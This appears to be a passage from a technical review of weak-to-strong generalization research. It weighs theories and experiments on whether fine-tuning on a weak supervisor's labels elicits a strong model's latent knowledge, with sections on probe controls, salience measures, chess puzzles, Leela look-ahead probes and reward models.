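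A student with fixed features can also improve on its supervisor without prior knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show this for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the teacher's penalty was too small, the teacher has fitted some of the noise in its data, and the student can remove part of that noise with its own penalty. If the teacher's penalty was already the best possible or too large, the student can't improve in this way. A student whose features are weighted sufficiently towards the correct direction can still do better, but that improvement depends on prior knowledge.

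### Theories in which the features change

Fixed-feature theories can't explain why fine-tuning might beat a probe on the same activations, because they assume the activations don't change. Three recent papers, starting from very different assumptions, let training change a small network's features.

Moniri and Hassani assume that the correct output is the sum of an easy function of one direction in the input and a hard function of another. A function is hard here if it has no linear trend along its direction, as when it depends only on the square of the input. The teacher starts from random weights and takes one training step, which is enough to find the easy direction but not the hard one. They also assume that the student's weights already point partly along the hard direction. After one step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights point partly along both.

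Moniri and Hassani give the example of a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The student can already reason, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, and the teacher supplies the vocabulary and grammar. Holding the conversation requires both eliciting the student's reasoning and teaching it the language. They caution that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget how to reason.

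A student with no prior knowledge can also outperform its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) starts the strong model from random weights. Each input has three patches, and the label depends on patterns in two of them. Some inputs contain only easy patterns, some only hard ones, and some both. A hard pattern can appear with either sign. Reversing the sign reverses the pattern's contribution to a linear score, so the linear supervisor is at chance on inputs with only hard patterns. A small ReLU network can ignore the sign, since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|.

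The student learns the hard patterns from inputs that contain both easy and hard ones. The supervisor labels most of these inputs correctly from the easy pattern, so the hard pattern usually appears with a correct label. In a simulation where 30% of the inputs had only hard patterns, the supervisor reached 85.1% accuracy. A student trained on 75 weakly labelled examples did about as well as the supervisor, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels.

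Oh and colleagues found a smaller effect with modified pictures of handwritten digits. With 1,000 training pictures, the student averaged 88.3% and its supervisor 85.9%. With 500, the student did worse than its supervisor (84.6% against 86.1%), though results varied by several points between runs. In the synthetic experiments of Yao and colleagues, a poorly pretrained student never outperformed its supervisor, so learning from scratch probably depends on having examples that combine easy and hard patterns. When such examples exist, a student that beats its supervisor does not necessarily have latent knowledge.

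*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes an assumption between these two. The strong model starts with a small subspace that contains the direction needed for the task, but not the direction itself. The weak model has already learned that direction almost exactly. If the subspace has s dimensions, the strong model needs roughly s^(3/2) training examples to find the direction, however many dimensions the input has.

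In their simulation, the input had 1,024 dimensions and the relevant subspace had 128. Within 10,000 steps, the weak-to-strong student's suitably initialised neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect. Its neurons for a second task kept an alignment of about 1 with their own direction. A comparison model trained on correct labels had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps, and many of its neurons for the second task had drifted towards the target direction. Its slower progress doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the student's inputs were concentrated in the relevant subspace, while the comparison model's were spread over all 1,024 dimensions.

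Awano and Suzuki describe the process as eliciting latent knowledge. The subspace was already there, but the particular direction came from the weak model. The supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student can align with that direction. The student surpasses the supervisor by keeping its other abilities, which the specialised supervisor never had. The paper leaves out the training of the student's last layer, so its guarantees cover the student's features but not the accuracy of its answers.

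### Does the rise from 72% to 78% show elicitation?

In the founding study, fine-tuning the model on weak labels first raised the accuracy of a linear probe trained on ground-truth labels from 72% to 78%. The study takes this to mean that fine-tuning had made the representation of the correct concept more linear in the activations. A natural reading is that the model already had the knowledge and that training put it in a form a linear probe could use.

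Some of the rise may have a simpler explanation. The fine-tuned student's answer is a linear function of the same activations, so a new probe trained on enough labels can do at least about as well as the student just by reproducing that answer. If the student had scored 76%, for instance, four of the six points would only reflect its advantage over the original probe, and the other two would point to information that its answers didn't express.

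Neither part shows where the information came from. The supervisor had trained on ground truth for half of the data, so it may have learned something about the task that the strong model didn't know and passed it on through its labels. The strong model could also have learned a rule from the labels that neither model had before, as in the simulation by Oh and colleagues. In both cases, fine-tuning would make the correct answer more linearly readable without eliciting knowledge the strong model already had.

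### What the supervisor can add

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that supervisors do pass on knowledge of their own. They paired four weak models of one to three billion parameters with three strong models of seven to nine billion, and ran each pair on 15 of the founding study's language tasks. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy |
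|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if a model also had all of the supervisor's extra knowledge | 89.2% |

The supervisors were more accurate than the untrained strong models because they had already been trained on the task. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the supervisor was right on about 2.9% of questions that the strong model got wrong even after training on ground truth. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. The student averaged 42.2% on these questions, and they argue that its correct answers could only have come from the supervisor.

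On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on ground truth was right, the student averaged 71.9%, which the paper attributes to elicitation. These questions make up about 10% of the total (89.2 − 79.2). Multiplying each group's share of the questions by the student's accuracy on that group gives about 7 points of the student's 82.5% from the questions attributed to elicitation, and about 1 point from those attributed to the supervisor's extra knowledge. These figures are approximate because the averages combine many tasks and models.

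Both attributions are open to doubt. The founding study posed these tasks as yes/no questions, so a student that guessed would get about half of any such group right. Two copies of the same model can also disagree on borderline questions if their training differs slightly. The 42.2% would be better evidence of transfer if a second copy trained on ground truth, with a different random seed, did much worse on the same questions. The problem with the 71.9% is that Oh and colleagues' student, which had no knowledge to elicit, would also get many questions right where its supervisor was wrong.

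The second argument of Goel and colleagues uses the similarity of the two models' mistakes. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of yes/no questions if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are.

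Across tasks and model pairs, students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, falling to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Students learning something new from their supervisors could explain this pattern, but so could elicitation. An untrained model that answers "yes" to everything makes very different mistakes from a trained supervisor, and it may improve a great deal when training only moves its cutoff for answering "yes". Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

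Their results weaken the case that the rise from 72% to 78% was pure elicitation, but they don't show how much of it had another cause. The untrained model's activations may have contained most of the missing information, or the weak labels may have supplied a good part of it.

### Controls that could separate elicitation from new learning

The founding study doesn't report the controls needed to decide between these readings of its probe-after-fine-tuning experiment. Four controls would help, and all can be run on open models.

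Researchers could also train a non-linear probe, such as a small network, on the original model's final activations, using the same ground-truth labels as the linear probe. If it matched the fine-tuned model's 78% and clearly beat its own control-task accuracy, the activations already held enough information to explain the rise, and fine-tuning may only have rearranged it. If it stayed near the linear probe's 72%, elicitation from that layer would look less likely, though the network might just have had too few labels. The small supervisor's activations would again provide a baseline.

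Researchers can train linear probes on every layer of the untouched model and at several token positions. If a probe at a middle layer reached 78%, fine-tuning would not have needed to teach the model the answer. It could have carried forward information that used to fade before the last layer. For a fair comparison, researchers should search the fine-tuned model's layers in the same way.

**Fine-tuning on shuffled labels.** In this control, researchers randomly reassign the weak labels among the questions, fine-tune the model, and then fit a ground-truth probe. The model trains on the same text for as long, but the labels no longer carry information about individual questions. If the probe's score still rose to 78%, neither the supervisor's knowledge nor its indication of the task could be responsible, and the likely cause would be adaptation to the format and subject of the questions. If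 the rise disappeared, the labels must have mattered, but they could have either drawn out knowledge the model already had or added to it. A fall below 72% would suggest that fitting random labels had damaged the features, which would make the control hard to use. Stopping training early might limit the damage.

**Accuracy by number of labels.** Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with 50, 500 and 5,000 weak labels while keeping the final probe's ground-truth labels the same. The weak labels should be plain yes or no, because probabilities can carry more information. Fifty yes/no labels carry at most 50 bits, which may be enough to indicate which of the model's existing concepts is wanted but can't contain the facts needed to answer thousands of varied questions. As with the labels for a ground-truth probe, a rise in accuracy that came mostly from the first 50 labels would point to elicitation,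 while one that needed thousands would leave more room for teaching.

The theories partly support this use of label counts. In the model of Awano and Suzuki, the student needs fewer examples when pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller subspace, so a quick rise does indicate prior knowledge. But Wu and Sahai describe a student whose features already favour the right direction and which still needs many weak labels, because each one is so unreliable. Repeating the experiment with correct labels would help distinguish unreliable labels from a lack of prior knowledge. If 50 correct labels worked as well as 5,000 weak ones, the weak labels' errors would explain the slow rise, and the model would probably have had little to learn.

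## Does linear readability before training predict what fine-tuning brings out?

Two of these controls involve fine-tuning the strong model again, sometimes several times. Training a linear probe on the model before fine-tuning takes far less compute. If the probe's accuracy predicted how well fine-tuning will work, researchers could use it to identify where weak labels are likely to be enough.

There is some reason to expect linear readability before training to predict what fine-tuning brings out. Burns and colleagues suspect that weak-to-strong training works best when the task is "salient" to the strong model, meaning roughly that the model's existing representations already suit the task. They don't define the term exactly, and they list finding a good definition as an open problem.

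### Three measures of salience

Burns and colleagues name linear readability as one possible measure. If a probe comes close to the best solution, researchers could search among linear classifiers, a much smaller set than all the ways of changing a network's weights.

Another measure is how well a model does a task when prompted. If a short instruction or a few examples are enough for it to do the task well, its weights don't need to change.

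Burns and colleagues also suggest that bringing out a salient concept shouldn't require changing the model much. Researchers could measure the size of the change without ground truth, but the 2023 study doesn't report it. The study did test LoRA updates of different ranks in an attempt to beat full fine-tuning. The lowest rank that matches full fine-tuning would be a more useful measure of salience.

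The measures can give different results. With a plain prompt, the small Qwen3 model answered "yes" to everything, although a linear probe on its activations did very well. In the example with two readable bits, a linear probe is useless, but the model needs to change very little. DeepSeek-R1 can answer many difficult science questions when prompted, although a probe at the start of its reasoning finds almost nothing.

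Like a probe, a prompt that asks for "1" or "0" relies on a linear readout of the model's final activations, so a probe fitted to those activations could do at least as well, given enough labels. A prompt can still beat a probe fitted to activations from the question alone, because the prompt's instruction and examples change the activations.

### Prompting on seven language tasks

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks, which covered science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and ethics. In each prompt, they described the format and told the model to answer 1 or 0. For the science questions, they told it that a question and an answer would follow, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct. They tested these instructions alone and with five worked examples, which, like the fine-tuning, used ground-truth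 labels.

Prompting worked poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the larger models. In the largest models, prompting with five examples became competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

This is good evidence that those models already had most of the relevant knowledge, because five examples can show what the task is but can't teach the science needed for thousands of other questions. If the model in the five-way comparison was also among the largest and its tasks were similar, much of fine-tuning's lead over the ground-truth probe's 72% probably came from knowledge that the probe had missed.

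The researchers also had a weak supervisor label the five examples in the prompt. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, all five labels are correct in only about 17% of prompts (0.7⁵). Accuracy was lower than with correct examples, and it rose with better supervisors. In small students, prompting with weak labels did much worse than fine-tuning on them. In the largest students, prompting did about as well or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

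Burns and colleagues warn that these results may overstate how well prompting works. They conjecture, but had not tested, that the pretraining text probably contained similar questions and that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works especially well when the model has learned to predict that kind of text. If they are right, success with a prompt partly measures how familiar a task's format is, and could be low for knowledge that never appeared as questions and answers. The DINO image networks are an extreme case, since nobody can prompt them at all.

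### A measure that needs no labels

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies how to predict which supervisor will produce the best student. It keeps the strong model and the task fixed, varies the supervisor, and computes its predictive measure using only the representations of the strong model and the supervisor.

Each model turns the training questions into vectors. A linear readout of these vectors can produce some patterns of answers across the questions but not others. Let P_w be a projection onto the patterns that the weak model's representations can produce, and P_s the same for the strong model. Both count only the prominent directions in the representations, because what a model learns through these is what carries over to new questions. The measure is

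‖P_s (I − P_w)‖

where I − P_w keeps the patterns that the weak model can't produce, P_s keeps whatever part of them the strong model can, and the double bars stand for the most that this combined operation can leave of any pattern. The result lies between 0 and 1. The supervisor makes errors where its representations fall short, and the student copies those errors that its own representations can express. A lower value should therefore mean a better student.

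In the paper's example, the task is to predict a number y. The strong model's prominent direction contains y itself, while the weak model's contains √η y + √(1 − η) ζ, where ζ is noise unrelated to y and η sets how clear the signal is. Both y and ζ have variance 1. With η = 0.6, the weak supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, and its average squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.40. The strong student can express the 0.6y but not the noise, so its error on new examples falls to 0.4², or 0.16. This remaining error comes entirely from predicting values too close to zero, as the supervisor does. The measure is √(1 − η), or about 0.63. With η = 0.9, the measure drops to 0.32 and the student's error to 0.01.

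The experiments on language models used 52 models and five tasks:

| Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | two sets of ethics questions | linear classifier on fixed embeddings |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | full fine-tuning |

Another experiment used 150 small transformers as supervisors for predicting properties of molecules. In all three experiments, the paper's measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error. On the reading comprehension task, among supervisors with smaller representations, the size of the representations predicted the student's error poorly, but the measure still predicted it well.

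All of these students trained on weak labels, and the Qwen-7B students had all their weights updated, so the study bears directly on weak-to-strong fine-tuning. But it doesn't test linear readability as a predictor. Within each correlation, every student has the same strong model and task, so a ground-truth probe on the strong model would give the same score for all of them. The study predicts how much damage a given supervisor's errors will do, but not which tasks a strong model is ready for.

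For full fine-tuning, the measure worked less well with last-layer activations than with activations from the whole model, which matters for anyone who wants to use a last-layer probe to forecast the result of fine-tuning. The paper attributes the difference to interactions between layers during fine-tuning.

### Probe accuracy during pretraining

Yao and colleagues did use probe accuracy as the predictor. They, too, trained students on weak labels, but varied how much pretraining the strong model had. At each checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, they measured the accuracy of a linear probe and of a weak-to-strong student. The tasks were to predict which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful, and the supervisors were models of about one billion parameters.

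At the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints, students essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Their accuracy then climbed before levelling off and fluctuating. Checkpoints with more accurate probes also had more accurate students. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, R² was about 0.90, meaning that a linear fit to probe accuracy explains about 90% of the variation in student performance. Probe accuracy predicted student performance better than the model's loss on ordinary text did, though that loss is the standard measure of pretraining progress.

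The correlation is high, but it may largely reflect overlap between the two measurements. If the students were themselves probes trained on weak labels, as the paper's description suggests, we would expect the two accuracies to rise together, and their correlation wouldn't show that a probe can predict the result of fine-tuning the model's weights.

The paper's theory gives a reason to expect a threshold. In its simplified setting, the pretraining data vary most along a direction v, and the correct answer depends on a direction v*. The alignment between them is

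ρ = |v · v*|

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. This is close to a formal definition of salience, since it compares what stands out in the data with what the task requires. In simulations with 30 training steps, the student beat its supervisor only when ρ exceeded a critical value. The proof guarantees success only for students that start within a few degrees of v* (between 0.6° and 6.1°, depending on the network's activation function), but in the simulations a starting point up to about 50° away could be good enough. If language models behave similarly, a probe could show whether a task is above the threshold without predicting how large the gain will be.

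### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

The best evidence on whether linear readability predicts what fine-tuning brings out across tasks comes from fine-tuning with correct labels. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested 70 tasks on each of eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Each task starts from a relation the model may already know, such as which continent a place is on. The researchers replace each answer with a random animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra". They then fine-tune all the model's weights on sentences about an invented novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences never mention continents. Finally, the researchers ask for the animal of a place not in the training set, such as Munich. The model can get this right only by using something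 it already represents about Munich.

For each relation, Mehri and Schütze compared three numbers:

- **Linear readability** is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answer (Europe) from the untouched model's activation at the place name, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.
- **Recall** is how often the untouched model picks the right continent after "Paris is located in".
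- **Generalization** is how often the fine-tuned model picks the right animal for new places.

The probe first reduced each activation to 16 numbers, which leaves little capacity for memorisation, and its layer was chosen by cross-validation. The final test used only places that were not in the probe's training data.

Replacing continent labels with animals doesn't change which places are grouped together, so a probe trained on the animals would be the same probe with its outputs renamed. The study therefore in effect compares the ground-truth probe with ground-truth fine-tuning on 70 tasks, a comparison that can't be made from the 2023 averages.

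Within each model, readability correlated with generalization across relations at 0.87 to 0.92, while recall correlated with generalization at only 0.63 to 0.74. Every fine-tuned model had learned its training examples perfectly, so the differences were in what carried over to new places.

Readability and recall also go together, which makes it harder to tell which of them matters. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two quantities are related once a third is held constant. With L for readability, K for recall and G for generalization, the partial correlation of L and G is

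(r_LG − r_LK × r_GK) / √((1 − r_LK²)(1 − r_GK²))

Typical values in the study are 0.90 for r_LG and 0.70 for r_GK. If r_LK is 0.60, holding recall constant lowers the correlation between readability and generalization only from 0.90 to 0.84, while holding readability constant lowers the correlation between recall and generalization from 0.70 to 0.46. Across the eleven models, these partial correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 for readability and from 0.40 to 0.58 for recall.

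Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if a model can build on them in this way and "inert" if it can only recall them. A model may reliably state an inert fact when asked, and so know it by any ordinary standard, even though the linear probe scores poorly. In these cases, probe accuracy predicts well what fine-tuning on a related task will achieve but underestimates what the model knows.

None of the training labels were wrong, so the study did not test whether readability protects a student against a supervisor's errors. Readability could even hurt, because a readable feature that matches the supervisor's mistakes would make them easier to copy.

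### Could easy tasks explain the correlations?

A probe and a fine-tuned model are both likely to score well on an easy task. Their scores would then rise and fall together even if fine-tuning did not use the information the probe reads. Whether this can explain a correlation depends on what varies between data points.

| Study | What varies | Labels for fine-tuning | Possible common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
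| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | the supervisor | weak | better supervisors |
| Yao and colleagues | the pretraining checkpoint | weak | progress in pretraining |
| Mehri and Schütze | the task | correct | easier tasks |

The two studies with weak labels work on one dataset at a time, so their correlations can't come from some tasks being easier than others, but each has a different common cause to rule out. A supervisor with better pretraining gives more accurate labels, and its representations are probably also more like the strong model's. The comparison with representation size partly addresses this, but a comparison with the supervisor's own accuracy would be a stricter test. For the checkpoints, the common cause could be training time, because nearly everything about a language model improves during pretraining. Comparing the probe with the pretraining loss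 partly addresses this. A stricter test would use only late checkpoints, after the general improvement has levelled off, and check whether the probe and the student still rise and fall together.

Mehri and Schütze compare different tasks, so they have to account for how easy each task is. They control for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the names occur in a large sample of pretraining text. With these held constant, the correlation between readability and generalization is still 0.70 to 0.82. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts or locations, made almost no difference in the one model they tried it on.

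These controls are good, but they don't cover every way a task can be easy. For example, a surname often hints at a person's native language, which would help both the probe and the fine-tuned model even if the model knew nothing about that person. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations that depended only on spelling, but weaker cues could remain in others. A probe on a much smaller model, or on the names alone, would show how much such cues contribute.

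### Ranking tasks and agreeing about one task

A correlation of 0.9 means that the probe ranks tasks in roughly the right order, but its score on any one task can still differ from the fine-tuning score. Suppose a probe scores 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks, and fine-tuning scores 75%, 80% and 85%. The correlation is 1, but the probe is too low by 15 points on the hardest task and by 10 points on average. The ten-point gap from 2023 is therefore compatible with any correlation, including a perfect one.

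With both scores for many tasks, someone could correct for this by fitting a line and using it to predict the fine-tuning score for a new task. If the correlation is r, the prediction's typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the fine-tuning scores. For a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 4.4 points. This makes the prediction useful for choosing between tasks, but less useful for deciding whether a student that trails the ceiling by five points has left any knowledge unused.

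Even equal scores on one task don't show that the probe and the fine-tuned model rely on the same information. If two classifiers each answer 70% of the questions correctly, the share they both get right could be as low as 40%. Researchers have to compare the answers question by question to find out.

Mehri and Schütze did this with the 37,571 errors their fine-tuned models made. When a model wrongly answers "zebra" for Munich, translating the answer back yields "Asia", and they can check whether the probe or the model's recall before fine-tuning also ranked Asia highly for Munich. If several explanations fit an error, each gets part of the credit. As a baseline, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong, which preserves any overall tendency to answer with particular animals.

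| Explanation | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Recall's top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

The probe beats its baseline by 12.7 points, about three times recall's margin of 4.2. This is better evidence of a shared source than the correlations across tasks, because a task's overall ease can't explain why a model picks a particular wrong answer for a particular place. But the two explanations together account for only a third of the errors, so the probe is far from a complete description of what fine-tuning does.

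The same idea would need adapting for weak-to-strong experiments on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Researchers could split the test questions that the supervisor gets wrong by whether a ground-truth probe on the strong model before fine-tuning gets them right. If the student corrects its supervisor on 70% of the questions the probe gets right and 40% of the others, its corrections at least correlate with the probe's correct answers. Differences in difficulty could also produce this pattern, so the comparison needs a second probe, fitted in the same way to an unrelated model of similar accuracy. If that probe predicts the student's corrections equally well, the pattern reflects which questions are easy rather than what this particular model had stored.

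## Chess puzzles and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues report no probe results for chess puzzles and reward modelling, the two tasks on which weak-to-strong fine-tuning did worst. Without probe results, the poor fine-tuning results don't show whether the models had less linearly readable knowledge about chess and human preferences than about language.

### Fine-tuning on chess puzzles

The GPT-4 models' pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves, between players with an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of at least 1800. The puzzles use the same format, but the answer to a puzzle is the best move, whereas the games record whatever moves the players chose.

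PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because larger models have higher ceilings, as in the AlexNet experiment. But the students' accuracy also levelled off with size, and Burns and colleagues suspect that the largest may have done worse than smaller ones.

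The researchers also tested each model on the puzzles without fine-tuning. Larger models solved more of them, and some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer than the same model had before fine-tuning. The original model solved puzzles without a probe or correct labels, so this is behavioural evidence that fine-tuning on weak labels suppressed knowledge the model already had.

The PGR can hide such a loss because it measures the student's gain over the supervisor rather than over the untrained model. If the supervisor solves 15% of the puzzles, the student 25% and the ceiling model 65%, the PGR is 20%, which looks like modest progress. But if the student solved 30% before training, training lowered its score by 5 percentage points.

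Wrong labels may not be the only cause. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labelled easy puzzles. They measured difficulty by each puzzle's Elo rating, which lichess.org bases on how people do on it. Even models trained only on puzzles rated 800 or lower did well on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, models trained on easy puzzles did about as well as the untrained model, or slightly worse. The puzzles a weak supervisor labels correctly are probably mostly easy, so training on even the correct labels may make its student somewhat worse at hard puzzles. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, however, training on easy science questions prepared models well for hard ones.

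### Bootstrapping

PGR was much higher when the gap between models was small, so Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping to replace the one large step from supervisor to final student with three smaller ones, through two models of intermediate size. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With ordinary training, accuracy had flattened as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. The same method gave only small improvements on the language tasks in preliminary tests, and none in reward modelling. This makes sense, because chess was the only one of the three settings where PGR fell as the gap grew, and so the only one where smaller steps offered an obvious benefit.

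The final student had the same pretraining as before and nobody gave it correct labels, so its low PGR under ordinary training wasn't the best it could do with weak supervision. It is less certain that bootstrapping only brought out the student's own knowledge, because the intermediate models had also learned chess in pretraining and could have passed on some of that knowledge.

### Two ways to probe for a chess move

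A yes/no probe doesn't fit chess, because each position has many possible moves and these change from one position to the next. Treating every possible move as a separate class would leave most classes with very few examples. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of start and end squares, so 50,000 puzzles would average about 12 per pair, and many pairs would have none.

One workable design scores each legal move. Researchers add a legal move m to the game so far, run the text through the frozen model, and record the final activation h_m. The probe's score for the move is w · h_m, and its answer is the move with the highest score. They choose w to make the correct moves as probable as possible under

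p(m) = e^(w · h_m) / (the sum of e^(w · h_k) over all legal moves k)

A random guess among 35 legal moves is right about 3% of the time. In this design, the probe can be trained on the correct moves to get lp(gt) or on the supervisor's moves to get lp(weak).

The notation itself gives the probe clues, because it marks captures with "x" and checks with "+", and puzzle solutions are often captures, checks or both. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used 8,648 puzzles to study a chess network, and 77% of the correct moves gave check and 78% were captures. A probe could do well by ranking such moves higher, so it needs to beat a classifier given only the type of move.

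This design also lets the model read each candidate move before the probe scores it. The model may recognise a good move that it would not have found itself, so a high score wouldn't show that it had solved the puzzle before seeing the move.

A design without this advantage uses only the activation h just before the move. It has one set of weights for each origin square and one for each destination square, and scores a move from square s to square t as

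score(s → t) = a_s · h + b_t · h

The probe then picks the legal move with the highest total. When a pawn promotes, it also has to predict the new piece.

Adding the scores for the origin and destination squares can favour a move that the activations don't support. Suppose the activations equally support a queen move from d1 to h5 and a knight move from e5 to g4. Both origins and both destinations score highly, so moving the queen from d1 to g4 does too, even if that move is terrible. Predicting the destination first, and then the origin given that destination, avoids the problem. Another option for language models is to predict the piece and its destination, because chess notation usually gives those instead of the origin square.

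### A readable board is not a readable best move

Most existing chess probes predict something other than the best move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models on 16 million games, with no information about the rules. He then fitted linear probes to predict whether each square was empty or held one of 12 kinds of piece.

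The best probe on the larger, 50-million-parameter model classified 99.6% of squares correctly in games outside the model's training data. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 74.7%, so training accounts for much of the result. The model also used this information. When Karvonen subtracted the direction for a piece from the activations, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% without this change.

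Yet the model was a weak player. It won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which Karvonen estimates at around 1300 Elo. The board determines the best move, just as a logic puzzle determines its solution, but the player still has to calculate it. A probe that finds the position of every piece shows that the model has the input to that calculation.

On a board of 64 squares, 99.6% accuracy per square still means an average of about one wrong square in every four positions, and one misplaced piece can change which move is best.

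Label coding also affects whether a probe succeeds. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess models succeeded when the labels marked pieces as "mine" or "yours" and failed when they marked them as white or black. The failure resembles the earlier example with two readable bits, because a piece is white if it belongs to the player to move and it is White's turn, or if neither is true. Karvonen avoided the problem by using "mine" and "yours" and fitting separate probes for White's and Black's turns. A probe for the best move would probably also do better if researchers numbered the squares from the moving player's point of view.

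Karvonen's model also encoded the players' skill. A linear probe separated players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. When games started with 20 random moves, adding a high-skill direction to the activations raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. On normal boards, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests this may be because random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves.

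Something similar could happen to a chess student in a weak-to-strong experiment. If the supervisor's labels look like a weak player's moves, the student may learn to play like a weak player while still being able to play better. This is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that the GPT-4 models may have been less familiar with weak play, because their pretraining games came from players rated 1800 or higher. Fitting a skill probe before and after training on weak labels would be an easy way to test the guess.

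### Probes for future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, came closer to probing for the best move. They studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without its usual search. The network has a separate activation vector for each square, and it scores a move using only the final vectors at the move's origin and destination squares.

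The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They used a probe to predict the player's move after the opponent's reply. The probe first finds that move's destination square by combining each square's vector with the vector at the first move's destination, then finds the origin square in a similar way. After layer 12, it was 92% accurate, compared with at most 15% on a network with random weights.

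The network also relied on this information. In layer 10, the researchers replaced the vector at the future destination square with one from a slightly altered position. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. When they did the same at squares without a special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

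Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

These results are good evidence that a network can calculate future moves internally, but they don't provide the missing chess value of lp(gt). The probe multiplies activations from two squares, so it isn't linear as the language-task probes are. A language model given a list of moves also has no separate vector for each square. And because Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, the probe decoded later moves in lines Leela had already found, rather than knowledge missing from its answers.

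### Correct moves that Leela discards

Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that Leela got wrong. They applied the network's own output layers to its intermediate activations, as in the logit lens, and found that the correct move was often the top choice at some middle layer before another move replaced it in the final output. They call such cases "forgotten puzzles".

A network with 15 layers could find the right move by accident, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The probe from Jenner and colleagues predicted the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the difference probably comes from the positions themselves. Interventions on the activations again showed that the future move affected the output.

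Leela has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Using this inconsistency would require running the network again on each new position, which amounts to one step of search.

The moves Leela chose instead were usually quiet and safe, while many of the correct moves involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to its opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifts in random directions helped far less.

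The shift restored discarded answers, but it also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Even so, the shift and the probe together make a convincing case that a network can calculate the right chess move and still play a wrong one. Leela's mistakes came from its own preferences rather than a weak supervisor's labels, so the study doesn't show that the 2023 students kept their solutions in the same way. It does show that the students' low accuracy isn't enough to determine whether they did.

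### How a reward model compares two replies

Reward modelling is much easier to probe than chess, because a reply's score is already linear in the final activations. If these are h₁ and h₂ for the two replies, the predicted probability that the rater preferred the second one is

σ((w · h₂ + b) − (w · h₁ + b)) = σ(w · (h₂ − h₁))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the replies score 1.2 and 2.0, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 69%. The constant b cancels out, so only w matters.

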